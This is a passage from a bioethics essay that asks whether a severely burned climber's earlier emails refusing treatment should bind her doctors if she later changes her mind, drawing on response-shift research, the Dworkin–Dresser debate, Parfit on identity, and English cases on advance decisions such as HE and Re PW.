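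Surveys of disabled people, like those of burn survivors, leave out everyone who died. They may also miss people who cannot communicate or are too depressed to reply. If people who are doing badly drop out more often, the results will make life with the condition look better than it is for the whole group.

The gap between patients' and outsiders' ratings does not measure change, because the two groups are different people and nobody asked the patients for a rating before they became ill. The gap is consistent with people changing their minds after an injury, but only a study that asks the same people before and after could show how many do.

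### Why people misjudge a life they have not lived

Damschroder and colleagues discuss one explanation for the gap, which combines two separate mistakes. In this explanation, healthy people concentrate on the bad aspects of the condition's onset, and they do not consider that they could adapt to it emotionally.

One mistake is focusing on what would be lost. When the climber imagined life with severe burns, she probably thought of her face, her hands and the mountains. She is less likely to have thought about breakfast, arguments with her sister or a good book, although these would take up much of her day and the burns might affect them less.

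The other mistake is failing to foresee adaptation. A person could accurately picture an ordinary day with severe burns and still assume that she will feel as bad about it in the fifth year as in the first week. Murali and colleagues mention a related error, projection bias, which is the tendency to assume that present preferences will last even though health, emotions and understanding may change.

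Damschroder's group tried to correct the second mistake with an exercise in which people considered their own ability to adapt to difficult situations. In their earlier research, people who did the exercise gave paraplegia a higher value on a simple rating scale. The exercise made no difference in the 2005 experiment, which used the time trade-off and the standard gamble.

The researchers speculate that thinking about adaptation changes how people expect an illness to feel, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. If so, a doctor might convince the climber that she would eventually be fairly happy and still not persuade her to accept the grafts. The result also suggests that her refusal may not rest only on a wrong prediction of how she would feel.

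### Three ways the same question can get a new answer

People make the mistakes of focusing on losses and overlooking adaptation before they become ill or injured. Response shift happens afterwards, when the illness or injury changes how a person understands and answers a question about her life. Researchers divide it into recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation.

Recalibration is a change in a person's internal scale. Before the explosion, the climber might have rated a torn shoulder as 7 out of 10 for pain. After months of dressing changes, she might rate the same sensation a 3, because she now compares it with a much worse pain. Her rating has changed even though she feels the same sensation and dislikes it just as much.

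Reprioritisation is a change in how much different things matter to a person. Before the injury, she might have ranked climbing first and her family third among the things that made life worth living. Two years after it, she might rank her sister first and not mention climbing. This is the part of response shift that most clearly involves her values.

Etkind and colleagues distinguish two degrees of reprioritisation. In relative reprioritisation, a person puts a different aim first, although she may still rate all of her aims as important. In absolute reprioritisation, she rates an aim as more or less important in itself than she did before. Relative reprioritisation happens much more easily, so a new top aim is weaker evidence of a break with her earlier values than a large drop in the importance of something she used to consider essential.

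Reconceptualisation is a change in what a concept means to a person. Before her injury, the climber would have called herself independent because she could haul herself up a cliff and cook her own dinner. Afterwards, she might call herself independent because she decides when her carer comes, what they do and where she goes. She would be sincere both times, but would mean something different by the word. It is hard to say whether she has given up an old value or found another way to satisfy it.

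### Changes that leave values alone

A person can also reverse her choice of treatment without any change in her values, most simply because she has new information. In three of the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences, and in one of these the change was towards aggressive care. If a surgeon corrected the climber's forecast about her hands, the climber might also reverse her refusal.

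Changed circumstances can have the same effect, as they seem to have had for Larry McAfee, an American engineer. In May 1985, when he was 29, a motorcycle crash left him completely paralysed and dependent on a ventilator. After his $1 million of insurance ran out, he lived in a series of nursing homes that were not used to young patients who were not dying. He devised a switch to turn off his own ventilator but found the process too painful to go through with unaided.

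In 1989 McAfee asked a court for permission to disconnect his ventilator and receive drugs to ease his death. The Supreme Court of Georgia ruled in November that he had the right to refuse treatment. He then moved into accessible housing with friends and decided to go on living. He died of natural causes in 1995.

McAfee had four years to adapt before he went to court, so time alone had not reconciled him to his life. Afterwards, his home and the people around him changed, but his injury and his need for a ventilator did not. The simplest explanation is that he had wanted a tolerable home all along and finally got one. The ruling may also have helped, because he now knew he could stop treatment if life became unbearable again.

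Either way, his request in 1989 was good evidence of what he wanted in a nursing home, but not of what he would want in a house with friends. Similarly, the climber wrote in her emails that she could not bear to depend on others, but she did not say whether she was picturing a stranger in an institution or a carer she had chosen herself.

Passing distress is harder to distinguish from a change of values, because a person in despair may sincerely say that nothing matters to her. In one study reviewed by Murali and colleagues, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to shift towards valuing quality of life over length of life. In another, depression was associated with changes in goals. Brendel says that cancer patients who want to end their lives tend to change their minds once doctors treat their depression. By contrast, she says, people who have lived for years with progressive diseases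 such as ALS often know, without being depressed or frightened, when they have reached their limit.

Moods can pass quickly. Murali and colleagues cite a study in which Chochinov and colleagues asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours. The patients' will to live rose and fell with their health and emotions, so a single interview could not have shown whether a patient's answer was typical.

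Finally, some changes are measurement noise. A person may misread a question, pick a neighbouring number or have no settled opinion. In Etkind and colleagues' study, some people told interviewers they expected their preferences to stay the same, but their questionnaire answers changed, while others expected changes that did not happen. The researchers thought this suggested that people find preferences hard to think about or put into words.

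A change of values should differ from all of these by lasting for months, persisting after the person has received accurate information and treatment for any depression, and affecting more than one decision. If the climber sold her ropes, stopped reading about expeditions and spent two years training as a teacher, that would be much stronger evidence than her saying on one bad morning that climbing no longer mattered. Even then, she might only be making the best of what she could still do.

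### Surrogates can change too

Someone who doubts the climber's emails might ask her sister instead. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince and colleagues write that surrogates get patients' preferences wrong in a third to a half of cases. On a yes-or-no question, an error rate of a half would be no better than a coin toss, and the pooled data do not support a rate that high. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports an average accuracy of 68% across 19,526 pairs of answers, though some studies may have found worse results.

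Even so, 68% accuracy is not impressive. If seven in ten patients would refuse a treatment, a surrogate could score 70% by answering "refuse" for every patient, without knowing anything about them.

Surrogates may err by reporting their own wishes as the patient's. *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness* (Kok, van Erp and colleagues, 2025) found this worry in several of the 30 works it reviewed on patients in comas and similar states. The people closest to a patient may be the best at interpreting her wishes but also the most likely to confuse them with their own.

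Families and patients have different preferences. In *Heterogeneity and changes in preferences for dying at home*, Gomes, Calanzani and colleagues (2013) describe a study of 77 cancer patients and their caregivers at a London hospice. On average across several interviews, 77% of the patients preferred to die at home, compared with 59% of the caregivers.

Murali and colleagues excluded studies of caregivers, so their rates of change cannot be applied to surrogates. But the causes that change patients' answers could easily change the answers of the climber's sister too. She learns what a skin graft involves, sleeps badly for three weeks, and then sees the climber squeeze a nurse's hand. Her own opinion of the treatment may change, and if she has been projecting it onto the climber, her account of what the climber would want will change with it. A doctor who heard "she would never want this"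 in the first week and "she's a fighter" in the fourth could mistake the sister's change of opinion for new information about the patient.

### What a rate of change means for one patient

Suppose a doctor concludes that about 30% of people like the climber change their minds about whether a severe disability is worse than death. The doctor then has a reason to treat her emails as uncertain evidence. But no one can tell from that figure whether she is in the 30% or the 70%, because it is the same for every patient in the group.

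The characteristics that a P3 uses are not very informative about whose preferences will change. Murali and colleagues found nine studies that examined demographic factors, and none linked age or gender to changes in preferences. The results for education and ethnicity were mixed. A patient's mood, her understanding of her prognosis and how clear her first preference was seem more useful, but a survey of similar people would not reveal these about the climber.

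The 30% figure also comes from people who are not much like the climber. Most studies in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of research on the last year of life, followed white older adults, usually defined as over 60 or 65, who lived at home in North America or Europe. Kok and colleagues point out that people with severe brain injuries are often young and have rarely discussed treatment in advance. The climber is more like them, but nobody has measured how often healthy people in their thirties change their minds after a catastrophic burn.

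How much the rate matters also depends on her situation. In situation B, where she has been sedated since the explosion, a rate of 30% can at most help predict what she might say if her doctors treat her and she recovers. In situation C, the doctors hardly need the rate, because she has already told her friends that she changed her mind.

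## Whether an earlier choice has moral authority over a changed patient

Suppose the climber's doctors knew for certain that she would change her mind within two years. They would still have to decide whether the woman who wrote the emails had the authority to refuse treatment on behalf of the woman who would later be glad of it. Knowing how often patients change their minds cannot settle that question.

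Philosophers have discussed this question mainly in connection with dementia. Advanced dementia permanently destroys memory and reasoning, but severe burns usually spare both, and patients who lose capacity under sedation often regain it. Some of the philosophers' arguments therefore apply directly to the climber, while others apply only if smoke has damaged her brain, as in situation D.

### Dworkin's case for precedent autonomy

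Precedent autonomy is the claimed authority of a person's earlier competent choices over her later treatment. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) defends it by asking why we should ever respect a choice that is bad for the person who makes it. One answer, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people generally know their own interests best. He rejects this because we also let people act against interests they recognise, as when a smoker wishes she didn't smoke or a patient turns down treatment so that someone needier can have it. Dworkin prefers the integrity view, on which autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values.

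1. Autonomy protects a person's ability to shape her whole life according to her own values.
2. What happens to her after she loses that ability is still part of her life.
3. So while she has the ability, she may decide how others should treat her later.
4. Once she has lost it, she can no longer revoke the decision.
5. Others must therefore follow the decision, even if she now wants something else.

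Dworkin tests the fourth step on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions. If the man pleads for blood while competent, Dworkin thinks his doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident that made the transfusion necessary also deranged him, and he asks for blood in that state, Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy. Dworkin explains the difference by saying that only the competent man has changed his mind. The man's predicted regret cannot explain it, because it is the same in both cases.

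This example applies directly to injury, without an analogy from dementia, because the patient has had an accident and will recover. If predicted regret does not cancel a competent request for treatment, it is hard to see how predicted gladness could cancel a competent refusal. Doctors who expected the climber to thank them later would need some reason other than her autonomy for treating her.

Dworkin admits that his argument has "austere consequences". If a man with dementia pleads for treatment he refused years earlier, Dworkin thinks respect for the man's autonomy requires his doctors to withhold the treatment. They may find this inhumane and may have good reasons to treat him anyway, but in Dworkin's view they would be overriding his autonomy.

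In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin added a distinction between experiential and critical interests, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. Experiential interests are interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are interests in having the things a person values come about, whether or not she experiences them. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in having it preserved, and someone could look after it for his sake even after he died. Dworkin thinks a person's interest in avoiding an undignified life can likewise continue after she stops understanding it.

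In situation B, where the climber has been sedated since the explosion, Dworkin might regard her refusal as still current. He notes that, in a sense, someone who is asleep or unconscious continues to object to a treatment. The sedated climber could still object to grafts, just as a sleeping vegetarian still objects to eating meat.

In situation C, where she recovers and tells her friends that she was wrong, Dworkin's argument favours her later view, because she changed her mind while she was still in charge of her life. But he also suggests, tentatively, that a patient whose choices are radically discontinuous with her former values may have lost the capacity for autonomy. That is plausible for some people with dementia, but after an injury it would allow doctors to treat any deep change of mind as a symptom. Two years on, the climber can explain what changed, holds her new view steadily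 and makes plans around it, so she has the ability that Dworkin wants to protect.

The answer in situation D depends on how much she has lost. Dworkin is concerned with her general ability to organise a life around values, whereas a clinician tests whether she can understand a particular operation. On his view, failing the clinical test is therefore not enough to give her earlier self authority over her.

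Dworkin also sets a condition that matters a great deal for predictors. Precedent autonomy requires evidence that the patient actually made a decision with circumstances like the present ones in mind, not just that refusal would suit her habits and character. He mentions that the family of Earle Spring, a Massachusetts man, persuaded a court to end his treatment by arguing that he had been a vital person who loved physical activity he could no longer manage. Dworkin thinks this kind of argument may help show what is best for a patient, but has nothing to do with respecting a decision. The climber's family could make the same argument about her.

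Her emails come closer to a decision than her love of exercise does, because they are about living disfigured and dependent, but like any remark to a friend they are only evidence. A P4's prediction is even further from a decision. Precedent autonomy protects only decisions she actually made, and even a prediction that was certain to be right would show only what she would have decided.

Some writers would require less evidence. Kok and colleagues describe a "coherence" view, on which a surrogate should look for the choice that best fits the patient's life story. Blustein, who defends this view, concedes that a story may have more than one intelligible continuation. A climber who prized her independence might choose to die rather than live without it, or she might persist after her injury as she did through fifteen years of difficult climbs. Dworkin gives a reason not to let anyone else choose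 between these continuations. He thinks autonomy exists so that people can make their own lives, and a life that others have made for someone is not her own work, however well it suits her.

### Dresser's reply that the present patient comes first

In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, published the same year as Dworkin's article, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disputes the idea that respecting incompetent patients means treating them like competent ones. She argues that people judge which lives are worth living by their own abilities and activities at the time, and that illness or injury often changes those judgements. Only a competent patient can act on the change. An incompetent patient can also no longer value having once exercised her autonomy, so following her old wishes gives her no present benefit and may harm her. Dresser concludes that those deciding for her should go by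 the interests she has now.

On this view, a patient's interests depend on her mental capacities. A barely conscious patient has an interest in avoiding pain and being comfortable. A patient who can respond to people and things around her also has an interest in doing what she enjoys. Any patient who might regain a higher level of functioning has an interest in regaining it. But Dresser thinks it is nonsense to claim that dignity or privacy affects the wellbeing of patients who can no longer understand either.

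Dresser objects, for example, that the court in Spring's case had no clear evidence of his earlier wishes but strong signs that treatment served his existing interests. Spring was 78 and senile but fully conscious, and doctors testified that he could live for five years with dialysis. He sometimes resisted it and needed heavy sedation, but he had gone along with it in earlier months when he was apparently competent, and according to press reports he had told his nurses that he wanted to live. The court relied on his wife and son, who said he would have wanted to stop dialysis.

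In situation D, Dresser's approach gives weight to the climber's enjoyment of music and her wish to see her sister, but it does not require staff to stop whenever she fights a dressing change. Dresser borrows the philosopher Tom Regan's distinction between preference interests, which concern what a patient likes or tries to avoid, and welfare interests, which concern what is good for her whether or not she likes it. Fighting the dressing change expresses a preference interest in avoiding pain, while healing is a welfare interest. Staff would have to weigh the two, and the pain would count against the dressing change. Dresser also allows that present interests can favour stopping treatment, as when a patient who once asked for every possible treatment now finds her condition so burdensome that continuing would harm her.

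In situation B, the climber has few present experiences to consider, but she has a large interest in recovery because her doctors expect her to regain her mental abilities. Dresser's standard therefore seems to favour treatment. But her interest is in a future life, and how good that life will be for her depends partly on what she will care about when she wakes. Applying the standard therefore requires some speculation about an absent person's values, which it was supposed to avoid.

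Dworkin's distinction between interests supplies another reply. If the climber has a critical interest in not living dependently, that interest may survive her inability to think about it, just as the sailor's boat may still matter for his sake. Dresser can answer that the boat has no wishes or feelings, whereas the patient may suffer from the decision or lose a life she enjoys. In a later response, *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, but she does not reject directives altogether.

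In situation C, when the infection leaves the climber unconscious again, Dresser would still start from the climber's interests at that moment. The climber's later statements would be useful evidence about what living with the injuries is like for her, but neither they nor the emails would bind her doctors.

Someone must also judge how good a patient's life is. Dresser (2004), in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, warns that healthy people may undervalue lives with disabilities they have never had. She describes a proposal to leave such judgements to competent patients who have been ill or injured themselves, which in the climber's case would mean asking burn survivors.

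### Patients who can still value something

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts Dworkin's emphasis on values but argues, against him, that people with dementia can still form critical interests and can still have the capacity for autonomy. Dworkin treats the ability to value something and the ability to work out how to act on that value in a complicated world as one, and her argument depends on separating them. Someone with failing short-term memory may still believe that family matters but be unable to arrange a visit.

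Jaworska argues that the ability to value gives a person's view authority. So if a patient still has that ability, her present values should guide her treatment, even if they conflict with those she held before. A surrogate can help with whatever else the decision requires. Franklin-Hall (2024) explains in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that valuing requires little on Jaworska's view. A person must be able to give some account of what makes the thing she values worthwhile and recognise that she could be wrong. She need not have a view about what makes her whole life a success.

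This is probably the most useful argument for situation D, because it identifies what doctors should look for. If the climber asks for her sister and can say that being with her is important, she has a value, and her surrogate should take it seriously as a reason to keep her alive. Her pleasure in music, however, might be only a pleasure, and her resistance to dressing changes only a response to pain. In later work, Jaworska lowered the requirement from valuing to caring, which involves a lasting and organised pattern of emotional attention. The climber might then qualify even if she could not explain why her sister mattered, as long as she kept looking for her and worried when she was late.

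Seana Shiffrin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, would protect even more of a patient's present choices. She thinks much of the point of autonomy is to control one's experience by making choices, which a person can do without considered values. On this view, the climber's resistance to a dressing change has some authority just because it is an exercise of her will. A defender of Dworkin can grant that such control matters but hold that acting on values matters much more. Shiffrin's view is also hard to apply in practice, because the climber may resist life-saving treatment in the morning and say in the afternoon that she wants to live. Appealing to her will does not settle which of these to follow.

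Franklin-Hall makes a different objection. Dworkin and Jaworska both let a person's present values govern until she falls below some mental threshold, and then bring back her old ones. It is odd for old values to count for nothing above the threshold if they still matter, or to start counting below it if they don't.

Franklin-Hall proposes assessing each value separately. A former value still counts towards a person's good unless she can understand what she used to value and why, and has given it up. In one of his cases, Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia, happily gives family heirlooms to her neighbours, although she used to care a lot about keeping them in the family. When her daughter reminds her of this, she makes a joke and changes the subject. If she can no longer think critically about why the heirlooms mattered, Franklin-Hall would say that she no longer grasps the value but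 has not revised it. It still has some bearing on what is good for her, alongside the pleasure she takes in giving.

Someone could put a similar question to the climber in situation D. She has revised the value if she remembers why she wanted to be independent and says she no longer minds having help, but not if the idea now means nothing to her. In situation C she has plainly revised it. Franklin-Hall is writing about wellbeing rather than a patient's right to decide, and he deliberately avoids life-and-death cases because he thinks they distort the discussion. His test could therefore show that independence still matters to the climber's good without showing that it matters enough to justify letting her die.

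### Whether the changed patient is the same person

All of this assumes that the earlier and later patients are the same person. Dworkin acknowledges that many of his conclusions about dementia would fail if they were not. Dresser argues that they may not be the same person, drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that identity over time comes in degrees.

1. A person may make decisions about her own future, but not about someone else's.
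2. How far two stages of a life belong to the same person depends on psychological connections between them, such as memories, intentions, beliefs and desires.
3. A severe illness or injury can break many of these connections.
4. The earlier person's decisions therefore lose authority over the later one as the connections weaken.

Parfit's own example is about losing political ideals, not dementia. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in a few years and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man asking for her consent as a corrupted later self. Parfit thinks that when her husband does ask, she could plausibly believe he cannot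 release her from the promise, because she made it to someone who no longer exists.

The nobleman's memory is fine, so a change of ideals alone might seem to divide one self from another, which would make the argument relevant to burns. But the example also shows that the theory does not always favour the later self, since the wife has a reason to hold her husband to what the young man wanted. Dresser asks whether she should be bound when her present husband has so much to lose. The question would be more pressing if the climber had made her sister promise to refuse treatment for her, whatever the climber might say later, because the climber would lose her life rather than property. If the climber had become another person, it would be even harder to justify letting her die on a stranger's instructions.

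Most people with burns keep too many connections to their earlier selves for the argument to work. Two years after the explosion, the climber remembers writing the emails and knows the injured partner whom her blog post was about. She has the same sister and many of the same opinions, and she can explain why dependence bothers her less than it used to. She can compare her old view with her new one because both are hers. A person with advanced dementia, by contrast, may not remember her former life or know that she once held another view. If losing one important value made someone a new person, religious converts and many new parents would be new people and would no longer owe their old debts. Situation D is less clear, because smoke damage might affect both memory and personality.

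Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock offer a reply even for cases in which identity has been lost. They agree that if the later patient is a different person, nobody else may control her affairs. But if the damage is so severe that the later patient is not a person at all, they think the earlier person has something like a property right over what she leaves behind, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is controversial when the successor is still conscious. Unlike a corpse, the climber in situation D has experiences, such as enjoying music. The reply is unnecessary for a burned patient who can talk about her life, because she is obviously a person and almost certainly the same one.

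Jeff McMahan makes a weaker claim, which does not require the earlier and later selves to be different people. He thinks the special concern we have for our own past and future should fade as psychological connections weaken. After severe dementia, little of this concern would link the earlier and later selves, and their interests would conflict much as two people's do. He still sides with the earlier self in such conflicts when the later one is no longer a person, partly because the earlier self occupied the longer and more substantial part of the life. Jaworska replies that a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to a successful life story, whereas the later self's survival is at stake.

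Neither of these reasons applies well to the climber. She is in her thirties and could live for another fifty years, so her life after the injury might be longer than her life before it. It would also be too long to dismiss as a brief ending that leaves the rest of the story intact. McMahan's idea about concern does apply. The climber will probably stay closely connected to the person she was, so even while writing the emails, she has good reason to care how her later self will feel.

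### Wishes formed without knowing the condition

An old refusal might also lack authority because the patient did not know what she was refusing. On the integrity view, Dworkin describes the choice we respect as an "informed wish". Research on misprediction suggests that people who have never had a disability tend to overestimate how badly it would affect them. If so, many of their refusals rest partly on a mistake and would deserve less weight than the considered refusal of someone who knows the condition.

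The bioethicist Mackenzie Graham makes this kind of argument about people with severe disorders of consciousness, some of whom have intermittent or hidden awareness. Kok and colleagues report his view that satisfying these patients' past preferences may not serve their current interests, because those preferences were misinformed. Graham wants surrogates to imagine how the patient is experiencing life now and to give priority to her experiential interests, which affect her current situation most.

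Scholten and colleagues object that an experience is not a preference. They argue that to prefer a treatment, a patient must be able to understand the options and reflect on them, which a minimally conscious patient cannot do. They would give priority to her past preferences because those are the only ones anyone can accurately know. Jennifer Hawkins finds this too simple and would rely on past preferences only when a patient has lost all or most of the capacities that matter for making decisions. Joseph Fins proposes combining past statements with present experience.

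Scholten gives a good reason not to read a treatment decision into a smile or a grimace, but this does not show that the past preference was well informed. In situation B, the climber's emails may be the clearest evidence of what she preferred, even if that preference was based on mistaken beliefs about life with burns.

A harder objection is that the argument could also cancel refusals that doctors must accept. In situation A, the climber has capacity and her doctors must accept her refusal, although she has no more experience of living with severe burns than she had when she wrote the emails. If ignorance of the condition cancelled a refusal, no newly injured patient could refuse anything. But a patient who decides at the time can ask about her own injuries and prognosis, and Dresser points out that an advance directive lacks such up-to-date information. It also lacks the continuing discussion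 with family, friends and professionals that helps patients see what their values imply. Surgeons could tell the climber in situation A how much use of her hands to expect, which no one could have told her when she wrote the emails, before her injury.

The objection is right that a choice can be binding without complete knowledge, but because of these differences, an old choice may still be worse informed than a present one. How much this matters depends on whether correcting the mistake would change the choice. The Jehovah's Witness would still have his reason for refusing transfusions if he were told they are safer than he thinks, but the climber might lose hers if she were told about her hands.

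An ill-informed wish may still count for something. In a 1986 New Jersey case about a woman diagnosed as being in a persistent vegetative state, an opinion research consultant testified that statements she had made before her disability did not necessarily represent what she might wish afterwards. The court still found her statements trustworthy. The consultant's general point about opinion change was no doubt true, but it gave the judge no reason to think that this woman had been mistaken or would have changed her mind.

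### Transformative experience

Doctors can correct a false belief about hand function, but some ignorance is harder to remove. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person cannot know what it is like until she has had it, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Having a child can be both. Someone deciding whether to have a child cannot tell how much she will value parenthood by imagining it, and it is unclear whether she should judge by her current preferences or by those she will acquire.

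Emily Walsh applied Paul's idea to dementia in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* (2020). The person who writes a directive has not experienced dementia, which will change both how she thinks and what she wants, so she is not in a privileged position to judge the life she is refusing. Walsh concludes that the preferences patients express after dementia begins deserve moral weight, and that the directive should not simply override them.

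Being badly burned is plausibly transformative in the epistemic sense, because the climber can't learn from a description what months of dressing changes are like or how it feels to live with a different face. It is less clear that it would transform her personally, since some survivors keep much the same priorities. Situation D is closest to Walsh's own case, because brain damage could change the climber's thinking as well as her circumstances, and she can still express preferences about the result.

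In situation B, there is no transformed patient to consult, so the argument weakens the emails without putting anything in their place. It would equally weaken an email asking for treatment no matter what, because its author wouldn't know what she was asking for either. Ignorance alone therefore cannot be a reason to treat. A doctor might add that the climber can refuse further treatment if she recovers capacity, whereas her death would be irreversible. That is a good reason to start treatment, but the climber would suffer pain because of it, as Cowart did.

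Paul's argument also has less force when a choice does not depend on what an experience is like. The Jehovah's Witness refuses blood because he thinks God forbids it, and living through a transfusion would not tell him whether he was right. If the climber refused treatment because she thought she would hate every day afterwards, her reason depended on an experience she had not had. Her reason depended much less on that experience if she thought it wrong to make her sister spend decades caring for her. Emails that say only that she would rather die do not show which reason she had.

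### Whether later contentment is only sour grapes

Suppose the climber does come to like her new life. A defender of her emails could say that she has merely lowered her standards. Jon Elster described this process in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He called a preference adaptive when a person forms it, without noticing, because better options are out of reach. The defender could argue that such preferences are poor evidence of what is good for someone. If the climber came to like dependence only because independence was no longer available, her contentment would be no reason to doubt her earlier refusal.

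Elster did not think every change that follows a loss of options is of this kind. People can also learn something about the options, and he thought preferences based on learning tend to survive when the old options return, whereas the fox would want the grapes again if he could reach them. If a new operation restored the climber's hands and she went straight back to the mountains, her claim that climbing no longer mattered would look like sour grapes. But going back would not show that she had been wrong to prefer life with damaged hands to death, because people can want their old abilities back and still be right that life without them was worth having.

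Elizabeth Barnes, who defends the view that being disabled need not make a person worse off overall, challenges the argument's starting assumption in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). People adapt to all sorts of facts about their bodies and circumstances, and we don't usually treat this as a defect in their judgement. We discount their contentment only if we already think they have adapted to something bad. A critic who dismisses disabled people's reports that their lives are good must therefore assume that disability is bad for them, when the reports are evidence about whether it is.

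The reply is persuasive about scars, a carer's help and not being able to climb, but less so about pain or neglect, where we have independent reasons to think something is wrong. A survivor who says she is used to untreated pain may well have an adaptive preference, and her doctors should still treat the pain. Barnes can accept this, because she does not claim that everything about a disability is good or that becoming disabled is easy.

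The climber's circumstances also shaped her earlier values. She was strong and healthy and spent her time with people who were too, so it is not surprising that she thought a life without strength was not worth living. If adapting values to circumstances discredits them, it discredits the emails as well. It would also be strange to apply this test only to her later view. When she is competent, as in situation C, her doctors have to respect her choice whether or not she reached it by adapting, just as they would respect an able-bodied patient's choice without asking where it came from. The objection about adaptation therefore matters mostly in situation B, where a doctor may cite her probable contentment as a reason to treat her now.

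### Where the positions agree

None of these positions would restore the authority of the climber's emails in situation C. Dworkin, Dresser, Jaworska and Franklin-Hall all accept that a competent person can revise what she said before. Theories of how to respect an unconscious patient's autonomy lead to the same result. *Deciding for the Incompetent* compares accounts based on what the patient would choose if she were competent, on her most recent values, and on her current values alone. After two years with burns, what she would choose and what she most recently valued both reflect her change of mind. If only current values count, she may have none while unconscious, but that doesn't support the emails either.

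They also largely agree about a patient who will never regain consciousness. Following an earlier refusal of treatment would not deprive such a patient of any new pleasures or attachments. Dresser thinks the patient still has an interest in the possibility of a misdiagnosis or an unexpected cure, but writes that most commentators consider this interest very small. Parfit's argument for protecting a new person does not apply if no new person has appeared.

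None of these writers thinks the emails settle the matter by themselves in situation B. Dresser would put the climber's interest in recovery first. Under Graham's and Walsh's arguments, her inexperience would count against the emails. Even Dworkin, who gives earlier choices the most authority, requires a decision about circumstances like these, and informal remarks to friends probably don't count as one. Without a decision, he would have her doctors do what is best for her and treat the emails as evidence of what that is. The writers would disagree much more sharply if she had signed a directive refusing a ventilator after disfiguring burns, and had talked to survivors before signing it.

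Disagreement is deepest in Situation D, because the climber may have lost the ability that Dworkin thinks she needs to revoke a decision but kept the ability that Jaworska thinks gives her a say. Yet Dworkin holds that an incompetent patient's preferences can matter to her best interests, and that there may be good reasons to grant a plea to live even when autonomy does not require it. So on all of these views, her doctors should at least take into account her statement that she does not want to die.

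## When the law stops treating an earlier statement as binding

If the climber had signed a directive, it would affect what her doctors may lawfully do. Informal remarks rarely bind doctors, but a refusal in the right form can, even if everyone at the bedside thinks it is a mistake. Courts in England and Wales have ruled several times on patients who signed such a refusal and later seemed to change.

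### What makes a refusal binding in England and Wales

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an adult with capacity can make an advance decision to refuse a specified treatment in case she later lacks capacity. She cannot use one to demand treatment. If the decision is valid and applicable, it has the same effect as a refusal by a patient with capacity, so doctors do not consider what would be best for her. The barrister Ruck Keene (2026) mentions Brenda Grant in *Advance Decisions*. Doctors fed her artificially for 22 months against the terms of her advance decision, and the hospital trust settled her family's claim for £45,000.

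A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, be signed by the patient and a witness, and state that it applies even if life is at risk. Ruck Keene also describes a man, D, who was frightened before an operation and gave his sister-in-law a signed letter refusing invasive treatment that would only prolong a life in a care home with little independence. No witness had signed the letter, so it was not a binding advance decision.

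The climber's emails have no witness either, and they do not mention grafts or ventilators. In situation B, her doctors would therefore have to decide in her best interests. English law still requires them to consider her past and present wishes, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her decision. They must also consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when. She may be able to decide for herself in a few weeks, which counts in favour of treating her now.

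A family's agreement that the patient would refuse treatment does not settle the matter. In *W Healthcare NHS Trust v KH and Others* (2004), the family of a 59-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis wanted her tube feeding to stop, but her doctors disagreed. The Court of Appeal found no sufficiently clear directive, so it had to decide what was in her best interests. It took into account that she would feel herself starve if feeding stopped.

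### HE and the patient who changed her faith

Suppose the climber had gone further than the emails and signed a witnessed statement refusing ventilation after disfiguring burns, even if her life was at risk. Under section 25 of the Act, the refusal would stop being valid if she withdrew it while she had capacity, which she could do without writing anything down. It would also lapse if she later signed a lasting power of attorney giving someone authority over the same treatment, or if she had done "anything else clearly inconsistent" with the refusal remaining her fixed decision.

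The best-known example of such inconsistency, *HE v Hospital NHS Trust and Another* (2003), predates the Act. A woman had signed a refusal of blood transfusions as a Jehovah's Witness. She later turned to Islam, which, as Ruck Keene observes, meant abandoning the central assumption behind her refusal. When she was too ill to decide, the High Court judge James Munby allowed her doctors to give her blood if she needed it.

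Munby held that anyone who claimed the patient had lacked capacity when she signed the directive had to prove it, while anyone who claimed that an undisputed directive had lapsed had to point to some sign of this, such as her words, her actions or the loss of the faith on which it rested. But because her life was at stake, he also required clear and convincing proof that the directive still held. Ruck Keene thinks this requirement is out of date, because Britain's highest court has reaffirmed that civil cases have a single standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, however serious the matter.

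The case is a clear example of a break in values, and the official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) also use a former Jehovah's Witness to illustrate inconsistent conduct. Munby did not have to predict whether the woman would be glad of the blood, because she had already given up the belief that made her refuse it. In situation B, the climber has not given up any such belief, even if a doctor is confident that she will change later.

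### Mrs W's two answers

Munby left open what should happen to a patient who has lost capacity but can still express wishes, as the climber can in situation D. In *Re PW*, Poole (2021) had to decide this for Mrs W, an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with Alzheimer's disease and a bleeding stomach tumour. She had signed a refusal of blood in 2001. She might die at any moment without a transfusion, but might live another five to ten years if she had one.

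At three in the afternoon, she told a geriatrician that she would accept blood if it would save her life, as long as it was "clean". Half an hour later she told him she would not accept it. When he said she would die, she replied that in that case she would die. The court heard the case by telephone that night and finished at 3.25 in the morning.

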